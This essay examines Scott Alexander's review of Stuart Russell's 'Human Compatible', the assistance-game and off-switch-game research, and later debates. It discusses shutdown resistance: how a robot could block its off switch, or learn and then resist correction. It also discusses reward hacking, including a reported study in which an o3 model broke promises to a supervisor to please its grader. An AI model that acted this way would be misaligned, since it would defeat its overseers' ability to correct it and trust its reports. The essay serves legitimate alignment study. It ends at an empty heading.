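# Scott Alexander's review of "Human Compatible" and the effort to make AI risk respectable to mainstream researchers

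## Russell's book and what Alexander made of it

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is a book for general readers about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible*, he discusses superintelligent machines, which would make better decisions than people in almost every field, and how people could keep control of them.

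On 30 January 2020 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, reviewed Russell's *Human Compatible* on his blog. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) covers, in five parts, the book's tone, its replies to sceptics, Russell's own research programme, his chapter on the misuse of present-day AI and, briefly, Alexander's doubts about his own reaction. Alexander recommended the book to both the general public and his regular readers. He most admired how Russell made a strange-sounding danger sound normal, but one of the methods Russell used to do this made him nervous.

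The book's core claim concerns what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give machines a fixed objective to pursue. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he adapted from the book, Russell argued that nobody can state such an objective completely and correctly, and that nobody could foresee or prevent the harm a superhuman machine would do in pursuing a wrong one. He wants to replace the standard model with machines that are unsure what people want and have to find out.

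Mainstream researchers, meaning people who publish at the main AI conferences and do not specialise in safety, had no settled view of this when the book came out. In a 2017 survey, machine-learning researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, but they disagreed on whether that made the problem important to work on, as Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) pointed out. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, ran another survey and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply written with a colleague, Russell complained that Etzioni had misconstrued Russell's own answer to the survey.

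Alexander had followed this argument about experts for years. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post from May 2015, he recalls that around 2007 people told him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they did, people objected that no real expert agreed. Alexander replied with a list of eminent AI researchers who had voiced concern, starting with Russell. The next year he tried to measure persuasion directly. For Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), he used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them either one of four essays on AI risk or a placebo essay on another subject.

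### The book as an artifact

The review opens with a joke about Clarke's First Law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right. Alexander wrote that Russell was only 58, but was distinguished. He argued that the book matters as an "artifact", apart from its contents, because a top AI scientist had thought AI safety worth a book. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled that role since 2014, but Bostrom is a philosopher. Alexander called Russell's book "just better" for this purpose because it was more recent and its author was closer to the subject. Bayesian Investor's *Human Compatible* (2020) had made much the same observation two weeks earlier, crediting Russell with more of the relevant prestige than any previous author on the topic.

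Russell's book is good evidence against the idea that only outsiders worry about AI risk. It is weaker evidence that "top scientists", in Alexander's plural, are worried. Russell had headed Alexander's own list of worried researchers five years before, so the book gave more weight to a name Alexander had already counted. And in the chapter Alexander singles out as the highlight of the book-as-artifact, Russell tells other well-known AI researchers that they are wrong, which he would not have needed to do if the field had come round to his view.

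Alexander calls Bostrom's book "unabashedly" weird. It explored such questions as what happens if an AI destroys humanity to stop people from turning it off, or converts the whole Earth into computing hardware. Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along without ever being startled. Yet when he leafed through it again, he found that the weird parts were all there, including a line by the roboticist Hans Moravec about cyberspace teeming with "unhuman superminds".

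Alexander's explanation is partly that Russell mentions the extreme scenarios without dwelling on them. Russell begins with things already in the news, such as Facebook and self-driving cars, and argues that their failures come from machines doing what people told them to do when people wanted something else. He then extends the point to future machines. The rest of the explanation is the domestic setting of Russell's examples. His usual superintelligence is Robbie, a sort of robot butler who shops for food and books appointments for his owner, Harriet. Bostrom's word "singleton", for a single power that runs the world, does not appear in the index.

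Alexander wrote that if aliens landed on the White House lawn, Russell could report it so that people would agree it was an interesting story and turn to the sports page. Russell comes close to doing this in the first chapter, where he prints an imaginary email from a superior alien civilization saying it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. Humanity replies with an out-of-office message. The aliens stand for superintelligence, so the content is about as extreme as anything in Bostrom, but it reads as office humour.

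Not every reviewer found the result normal. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, called the approach "practical and down-to-earth". But Leslie (2019), in a *Nature* review titled *Raging robots, hapless humans* and subtitled "The AI dystopia", was unconvinced that any "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

### Russell against the sceptics

In Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", Russell goes through the reasons researchers and commentators have given for not worrying. He puts the worst of them in a section headed "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and gives others a longer answer. One remark in that section is that superhuman AI is nothing to fear because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

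A report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, said that no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument or evidence in the report and suspected tribalism, with researchers defending their field against what they took for an attack. The comparison is funny and somewhat unfair, because Russell treats the sentence he quotes as a declaration that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, although it includes the word "probably" and is about robots of the kind seen in films.

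Russell replies to the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off by saying that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that and taken steps against it. Alexander summarises this as the behaviour of a "truly malicious" AI that hides its malice, which misses the point. Russell's machine resists because it will fail at its objective if someone turns it off, not out of malice or a wish to stay alive. Any fixed goal, even a harmless one, gives it this reason to resist, so the problem lies in the standard model rather than in a particular machine.

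Alexander also makes Russell sound more dismissive than he is of boxing, the proposal to seal a machine off so that it can only answer questions, a design known as Oracle AI. Russell's book does list difficulties. Such a machine would have an incentive to break out for more computing power, or to influence its questioners so that they ask only easy questions, and nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. But Russell thinks some of these problems may have solutions. At a 2018 workshop in Berkeley, participants discussed what they would do if they knew that superintelligence was less than a decade away. Russell's answer was to persuade the developers to build an Oracle first, since it would still be worth trillions of dollars and would almost certainly be easier to control than a machine free to act in the world. Alexander adds his own objection, which may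 be better than Russell's. He argues that keeping AI in boxes is about as plausible as keeping electricity in a box, since Russell expects nearly everybody to use AI for nearly everything.

Two of the replies deserve a closer test, because the review leans on them when it praises Russell's common sense.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. Russell accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and says a machine might surpass people on all the relevant ones, but his argument does not need that. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, for instance when recalling a sequence of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to an animal that survives only because people allow it. Alexander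 calls this technique "proving too much", which means showing that an argument, if it worked, would also establish something plainly false.

If each creature's abilities are written as a list of scores, one list clearly beats another only if it is at least as high on every entry and higher on some. If chimpanzees beat humans on memory, neither list beats the other, and Kelly is right that no overall ranking follows. But who ends up controlling whose habitat depends on what all of a creature's abilities together allow it to do, and some abilities matter far more than others. The reply therefore defeats Kelly's claim, though it does not show that machines will acquire the abilities that matter most. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell could accept the chimpanzee example and keep her objection to Russell's book. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), she argued that discussion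 of superhuman AI suffers from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence".

Russell's other reply is to Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work on a defence. Work has to begin while there is still enough time to finish a solution. Ng's remark concerns only how far off the danger is, and a distant danger is no reason to wait unless we know that a solution would take less time than we have.

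The economist Robin Hanson attacked the asteroid comparison in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*. Astronomers who spot an asteroid know what is coming and when. He thought a warning about superintelligence was more like a warning in 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons, when nobody could have done much useful about them. In such cases it is usually best to build up general resources and wait until one knows more. The asteroid comparison leaves out the condition that an early start helps only if early work reduces the work that remains.

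Hanson's objection weakens the asteroid analogy more than it weakens Russell's argument. His advice to wait assumes that people will know a lot more a decade before the danger arrives, and Russell tells a story that suggests they may not. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the newspaper report the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell also has a better analogy than the asteroid, in which people plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. This analogy doesn't depend on a known date, but it does need some evidence that useful work was already possible in 2019, and Russell can offer only his own research programme.

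### A small claim and a large demand

Alexander asks whether he or Russell is being too hard on the sceptics, and decides not. Russell is defending "a much weaker proposition" than the ones Bostrom focuses on. He argues only that AI will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe people should worry about this. He doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability or swarms of nanobots. Alexander thinks one has to "bend over backwards" to find counterarguments.

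Much of the book's respectability seems to come from here, and not only from Robbie and the jokes. A sceptic can attack Bostrom for the speed of the takeover or its exotic means, but Russell offers neither target. He guesses that superintelligence is around eighty years away, which he calls considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate, and he expects it to take several major breakthroughs. He still keeps much of Bostrom's logic. In chapter 6 he quotes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and he illustrates it by saying that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

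But the book argues for much more than the weak proposition. This is the main complaint in Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias. Russell seems to ask for a few people to look into a problem, Hanson wrote, but "his ask is actually much larger", since AI and the disciplines around it would have to give up fixed objectives altogether. The page numbers in Hanson's review support him. On pages 169 and 170, Russell closes chapter 6 by asking for a couple of researchers. On page 172 he says that machines built on the standard model will resist attempts to switch them off and acquire any resources that help them, and by page 179 he wants to steer AI "in a radically new direction". Hanson thought that Russell had not come close to justifying this. Even readers who find Russell's case stronger than Hanson did can see the gap. Getting from "machines may one day be smarter than us" to "the field must change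 its foundations" takes two further premises, that people will almost inevitably get the objective wrong and that the machine will then resist correction. Those premises are much closer to Bostrom's views, and Alexander's mother may have agreed to them without noticing.

Russell closes chapter 6 with a joke by Alexander, whom he credits by name, about how little the two camps differ. The "skeptics" hold that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The "believers" hold that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem. Alexander quotes this in his review and remarks, "I couldn't have put it better myself."

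They come from Slate Star Codex's 2015 post, where they follow the list of worried researchers. Alexander feared that his list would suggest two hostile camps. The sceptics he had read kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demands for a ban on research were foolish, and he agreed on both points. He quoted Yann LeCun of Facebook, probably the most vocal sceptic, saying that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for precautionary measures. Alexander qualified the passage a few paragraphs later, writing that there were "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act. These were mostly about whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody could prepare once it had begun. Sudden improvement is one of the assumptions Russell does without. Dihal, who counts herself a sceptic, accepted the joke but still disagreed with Russell, because she thought the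 emphasis should fall on "a few".

In 2015 Alexander cited Russell to show that real experts were worried. In 2019 Russell cited Alexander on how little the experts disagreed, and in 2020 Alexander presented Russell's book as proof that top scientists take the matter seriously.

### Strategy or autobiography

For most of the review, Alexander treats the book's normal tone as a feat of persuasion. In the last section, after marveling at the talent it must take to build the whole case up from normality, he writes, "But maybe it's not talent." He suggests that Russell may only have been retelling how he had reached the conclusion himself. Alexander had come to AI safety among transhumanists and lovers of novelty, who think up the most extreme scenario possible and back down if it turns out to be wrong, while Russell had come to it among sober researchers, who accept a new idea once the evidence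 overwhelms them.

The first chapter gives this some support. Russell recalls that the 1995 edition of his textbook ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he had become convinced that the question belonged in mainstream AI. That November he first presented his ideas in public, at an art gallery in south London. The audience was mostly retired people with no scientific training, so he had to avoid technical language. The email from the aliens comes from a later version of that talk. Russell reached his view slowly, through ordinary professional questions, and the book follows the same route fairly closely.

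Russell did care how he sounded, however. He says in the preface that he hopes to convince AI specialists to rethink their fundamental assumptions. He also describes a 2016 visit to Downing Street, where the prime minister's advisers feared that the argument over AI would turn out like the one over genetically modified crops. He shared some of that fear, because once there were pro-AI and anti-AI camps, only the most extreme voices would speak for each. This worry gave him a reason to write calmly, even if calm comes naturally to him.

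One reader of the review who had talked with Russell "a bit" thought Alexander's second guess was mostly right. The reader added that the story in *Human Compatible* was much closer to their own reasons for believing in the risk than the "traditional" futurist story. This is the impression of one person who was already convinced, but it suggests that Russell was not alone in coming to believe in the risk for unexciting reasons.

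## Machines uncertain about what people want

Russell's argument for starting early depends on there being useful work to do, and chapters 7 and 8 of *Human Compatible* describe what his Berkeley group had been doing. Russell proposes replacing the standard model's fixed objective with three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He thought AI researchers had ignored uncertain objectives of this kind, and called that "a huge blind spot".

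In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander explains the idea with paperclips. A powerful machine whose fixed objective is to make paperclips would bulldoze forests to dig paperclip mines and attack anyone who tried to deactivate it. A machine with an uncertain objective treats the order "Make paperclips!" as evidence about what the person wants. It assigns most of its probability to "convert this metal rod" and a little to "convert the entire world". Choosing wrong would take it further from its goal, so it asks the person which they meant.

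In Alexander's second example, the machine has started to convert his dog, and he shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine can't tell which of its actions was the mistake, but the lunge is evidence that continuing would make things worse by his standards, so it stays still and lets him turn it off.

Alexander said that all this sounded almost trivial written out, and that he had skipped "a lot of controversial math", on which the dog's survival in the example depends.

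### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, points out two flaws in using it to give machines the right goals. First, a robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that they want coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot looks on teaches it less well than one who stops to show it where the spare beans are.

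Their answer was a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. At each step both players see the state of the world and act, and their actions together determine how likely each next state is. Both then receive the same payoff, which depends on the state, the actions and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior, meaning how probable each value of θ was at the start. The players' interests never conflict, so any misalignment comes from what the robot doesn't know.

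The paper has its own paperclip example, in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. The robot's best move is to make 50 of each, worth 50, since 90 staples are worth only 45.9. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, and a robot with no other information would then make 90 more. The human does better to make one of each. That pair is worth 0.02 less than two staples, but a robot that expects to be taught can infer from it that the human values the two items almost equally. The human teaches and the robot learns because this raises their shared payoff, though neither is instructed to do so.

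### The off switch

The same four researchers analyzed the lunge for the off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) specifies that chance first picks the action's value, which the person learns but the robot does not.

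Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.2 to it being worth −20. The person who decides makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever value is true.

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
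| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

Deferring to a perfect judge gains 4 over acting, which is the expected harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

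The switch is useful to the robot only because the person's decision gives it information. If the person errs with probability e, deferring is worth 8 − 12e and acting is worth 4, so the robot should defer only when e is below 1/3. If the person decides by coin toss, deferring is worth 2, and the robot should ignore them.

If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the chance that the person errs. The robot then defers only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely certain, it acts without deferring whenever there is any chance of human error. This can be the right behaviour, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

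The flat error rate is a simplification. In the paper's own model, people err mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. The gain from deferring is then the variance of that belief times the person's average responsiveness to the true value, minus a penalty. The penalty is the size of the expected value times the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot defers more, but designers cannot make it as unsure as possible, because it would be useless. Its usefulness falls faster with uncertainty when it has more actions to choose from, which is worrying for anyone hoping to scale the idea up.

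So Alexander's dog is safe if the machine is still unsure what he wants and trusts him to know when his dog is in trouble.

### When the machine has finished learning

The review refers readers with "a more technical bent" to a criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worried about superintelligence for years before Russell's book. His *Problem of fully updated deference*, on Arbital, describes a machine with three candidate objectives that sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It could keep pursuing the first objective, switch to the second or the third, pursue a mixture, or shut down and leave matters to people who know the right answer. Under fairly generous assumptions, shutting down is the best of these five options. But the machine could also avoid shutdown, learn everything it can about the objective by watching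 people, and then pursue what it has learned.

For example, deferring is worth 6.8 to the robot in the table if the person errs 10% of the time. Suppose the robot could instead block the switch, watch until it was certain whether the action was good, and go ahead only if it was. That is worth 8 minus the value lost by watching, so the robot prefers it whenever the loss is less than 1.2. A machine that expects to reach this point later has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede something very close to this in the conclusion of the off-switch paper. The switch is the robot's only source of information in their model, and they note that with other sources it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

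The robot in this example ends up doing what the person wants, but Yudkowsky objects that a machine might learn the wrong objective. He thinks that any prior people currently know how to write down would probably lead a machine, after it had seen all the evidence, to an objective far from human values. The machine would then resist correction just as one with a fixed objective does.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, returns to the mathematics he had skipped. (CHAI is Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.) He admitted that he had struggled with Yudkowsky's argument "for a really long time". In his own sketch of it, a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, though not about whether to make paperclips, so people tell it that shutting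 down would serve its own goal. It asks what the colour is, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

Alexander distinguishes two kinds of success that are easy to confuse. The first, which MIRI calls a sovereign, is a machine with such good values that nobody would want to stop it. The second is a corrigible machine, which lets people stop and change it even though its values are flawed. Assistance games might help produce a sovereign without making a machine corrigible.

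Alexander also published Russell's replies, with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell said that learning human values is real progress over writing them down, just as a proven square-root algorithm is progress over guessing square roots. Yudkowsky agreed, but only for building a sovereign. Russell then argued that "keep observing" is an action in the off-switch game, so a machine that was not sure observing was harmless would ask about that too. This is true, but asking permission to keep observing is another round of the same game, and the machine will ask only if it trusts the person's answer enough.

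Russell mainly replied that the paperclip machine is completely certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its designers had given every better objective a probability of zero. Even if the prior excluded the true objective but allowed one that was 0.1% different, he wrote, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen well before it is certain.

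Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, who knew so much more than he did. He thought the crux was whether the machine could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong" model of what people want. On the narrower question of the off switch, Yudkowsky seems to be right, since uncertainty keeps the switch working only while the machine can learn something from the person that it can't learn more easily another way. Russell's argument from the 99.9% figure also assumes that a small mistake in the objective does little harm, yet much of his book is about objectives that leave out one thing and ruin everything else. But Russell is right that Yudkowsky's disaster requires a bad prior, so the design's safety depends mostly on a good prior, which nobody knows how to supply.

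### Choosing the prior

Alexander noted this difficulty in his 2020 review. He retells an example from the book in which a robot gathers excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents only at weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's prior gave that possibility zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies the prior by the evidence. If the prior allows for every possibility, the robot learns only what she wanted at one particular moment, such as 12:08 a.m. on 14 January while standing in her bedroom. Russell wrote that there was "no working example" of a machine that solves this, but that current thinking about machine learning covered the general idea. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring", which seems about right.

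A prior can also lead a robot to act wrongly without excluding the truth. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. Partway through, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape could continue with a block at the side or on top. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. If the robot initially gave that shape probability b, seeing the side block raises the probability to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below one half whenever b is below 1/3. So a robot that starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape will finish the wrong shape whatever the person does, because the task ends before it sees enough evidence to change its mind. This weakens Russell's reply to Yudkowsky, at least for tasks that end quickly.

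Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes the person is choosing moves to inform it. The robot treats the block at the side as a deliberate signal, and they proved that for a certain class of games this lets the robot learn what the person wants in one step. Critics of such robots worry about what happens when people are not trying to teach them.

All this concerns a robot that serves one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves several people with different payoffs, and found that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply. People may gain by misleading the robot about what they want, just as voters may gain by misreporting their preferences.

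### Signals and rewards

Alexander also credits Russell's scheme with solving wireheading, in which a machine seizes control of its own reward. His example is a robot that gets its reward when its owner says "Thank you, you successfully completed that task". A weak robot earns the thanks by taking out the trash, but a strong one holds its owner at gunpoint and makes them say it a million times. Russell's remedy is to separate the reward signal from the actual reward. The robot's goal is then to maximise what its owner wants, and the thanks are evidence that it has done so.

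This works inside an assistance game. A person with a gun to their head says thank you whether or not the trash has gone out, so the robot learns nothing from the words and gains nothing by extorting them. But the argument assumes that the robot's goal is the hidden payoff. Bayesian Investor raised this problem in 2020, asking how anyone would tell a machine that its predictions about people's preferences are not themselves the objective. Alexander's 2022 post raises the same problem for modern systems, which developers train by rewarding outputs that score well. That process has no natural place to insert an uncertain objective. Russell replied that this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

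Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested what ordinary training produces. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then gave each copy a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and which it could finish only by breaking that promise.

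The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model also sided more with the grader on questions of coding style, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

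This does not refute Russell, because nobody had trained o3 as an assistance game. It isn't quite wireheading either, since the model acted on what it believed about the grader and had not seized control of it. But the model did confuse the signal with the goal, as Russell warned, and the confusion grew during training. Højmark and colleagues explain that this is hard to remove because a model that pursues what its developers want and a model that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so training has no way to favour the first. The review's word "solves" was therefore too strong, since Russell's separation of signal and goal describes a machine that would not wirehead but leaves open how to train one.

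### Building assistants this way

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with ten or so possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues, 2025) sets an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. A standard learning algorithm failed, apparently because most blocks it placed early on were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The paper's new algorithm learns to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and uses these predictions to look ahead.

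With a simulated human, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's work from 245 actions to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections, in a small-scale version of Alexander's dog example. When a player broke a block or two off a wall it had built too high, it removed the other extra blocks. The study did not fully compare this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they like. Laidlaw and colleagues called RLHF the dominant technique for building AI assistants and left using assistance games to train language models to future work.

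Their sketch of that future work has the wireheading problem again. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the user's hidden task. They expect less deception, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. But the "actual reward" would then be the judge's score, and the assistant could learn to do whatever earns a high score, as o3 did with its grader. This problem did not arise in Minecraft, because the training program could compare the house with the plan block by block.

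*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026) applies the framework to conversation. It treats a chat as an assistance game in which the agent does not know the user's intent and must decide when a question is worth asking. A prompted language model simulates the user. This is still some way from training a commercial assistant on the principle.

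Unlike Alexander's paperclip machine, current models do not reliably ask when they are unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three models with instructions for placing pieces, some of them ambiguous. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, while GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.5 asked too few to show that they asked at the right times. All three asked more often when they were less sure which piece the instruction meant, but the researchers judged this signal too weak to be a clean trigger for questions.

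### Mathematics as persuasion

Alexander treats the Berkeley work as technical progress on a problem that Bostrom had left open, and doesn't count it among the things that made Russell's book respectable. He asks readers who have never lain awake over the problem to take his word that they may want to be "really grateful" for Russell.

The idea that a mathematical programme wins over academics still has some merit. *The Off-Switch Game* begins by observing that the debate about switching machines off had relied largely on informal arguments, and replaces them with a decision problem that a sceptic can check and change. Readers can find the problem interesting without believing in superintelligence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared at one of the main AI conferences in 2016 and *AssistanceZero* at another in 2025, and neither paper depends on a takeover scenario to justify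 the research. But both came from Russell's university, and he co-wrote both. They show that the field will publish this work, but not that it accepts his reasons for doing it.

The programme's opening premise may also have put some researchers off. Bayesian Investor doubted that the standard model was very standard, since no expert consensus promoted it and few people seemed to be defending it against Russell. On this view, the model is just a convenient way to discuss goals in the abstract, and researchers had sensibly put off a complication that had no clear benefit for the systems of the day. The name is easier to defend as a description of algorithms than of researchers' opinions, because search programs, constraint solvers and reinforcement learners all start from some specification of the goal, whatever their designers believe about human values. Researchers who study how people and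 robots work together are an exception, because they had already found that objectives are hard to write down.

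## Using today's harms to argue about tomorrow's

Few readers will come to worry about superintelligence through a theorem about off switches. Plenty of them already worry about Facebook, and *Human Compatible* starts there. Its argument from present harms goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems already do harm because they pursue a quantity that is easy to state in place of what people want.
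2. Developers will build more capable systems in the same way.
3. A more capable system will find more extreme ways to raise its quantity, including ways its designers never imagined.
4. So more capable systems will do greater harm.

Russell's best example is the social media feed. A company sets an algorithm to maximise clicks, which the algorithm can do either by learning what each person likes or by turning the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards the extremes. If this is what happened, it is a small, real version of the paperclip machine, since nobody at the company asked for it.

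In 2019, it was a guess that developers would keep building machines this way. The best support came later, when OpenAI's o3 learned to put satisfying its grader first. The obvious reply is that people fix visible problems. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander says he heard that YouTube's older recommendation algorithms were much worse than the one researchers had studied. If so, the old algorithms did harm and the company replaced them, which it could do because a recommendation algorithm can't stop engineers from changing it. Present harms therefore support a conclusion about greater harm, but to reach existential risk, Russell still needs his separate argument that a capable enough machine will resist correction.

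Many of the harms in the book don't fit the pattern. Russell's chapter on the misuse of AI covers harms such as surveillance, drones, deepfakes and job losses. A program that forges a video, a camera network that tracks dissidents and software that replaces clerks all do what their users intend. These harms may be good reasons to regulate AI, but they are poor evidence that machines will pursue the wrong goals.

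Misuse can support a different argument. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that AI's present harms could make other existential risks worse, whether or not anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on which videos are real might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The paper describes how this could happen but leaves estimates of the likelihood to later work. In this argument, deepfakes are relevant because they could weaken societies, and they don't have to be an early form of the problem Russell describes.

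### Crying wolf

Alexander called the misuse chapter "probably supposed to be an irrelevant middle chapter" but wrote more about it than about Russell's research programme. He thought Russell had made several of the harms sound worse than the evidence allowed. Russell knew most of the objections, as a careful reader would notice, but a hasty reader would come away believing that the machines are terrifying and leaders are powerless.

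Alexander also saw why this approach worked. Newspapers had already frightened people about deepfakes and radicalising algorithms, so Russell only had to mention them for readers to realise that they already thought AI was dangerous. He could then add that future AI would be dangerous in the same way, but more so.

This made Alexander nervous. Some people on the American right dismiss climatologists because they supposedly once worried about global cooling. Alexander pointed out that this is unfair, since global cooling "was never really a big thing". But he imagined people in 2040 dismissing warnings about superintelligence because AI scientists had once panicked over deepfakes, and he feared that their complaint might be fair. Those who fall for every panic about AI could lose their credibility just before they need it to warn about superintelligence.

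Alexander's own answer was "Haha, as if our society actually punished people for being wrong". He thought that the people who said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had not lost status, and neither had those who spent twenty years promoting "growth mindset", the idea that pupils do better if they believe ability can grow. He therefore concluded that Russell's approach was probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", though it still gave him an "ick" reaction.

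Alexander knew it looked odd for people who expect robots to destroy humanity to worry about being associated with people who expect fake videos to fool someone on YouTube. He argued that evidence can rule out a modest claim about the present while leaving open a wild claim about the far future, and he used the weather as an example. The next day's forecast high for San Francisco was 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and he thought runaway warming was more likely to boil the world in a century than the city was to reach 75 that day.

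His cynical answer gets a little support from the treatment of Yudkowsky, who once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) brought this up fifteen years after the deadline, but allowed that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

But the answer may be about the wrong audience. Pundits seldom face consequences for their errors, yet Russell hoped above all to persuade AI specialists, who know how a recommendation algorithm works and can tell when someone exaggerates what it does. A weak example probably hurts his case with them more than it helps.

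### How the 2020 examples turned out

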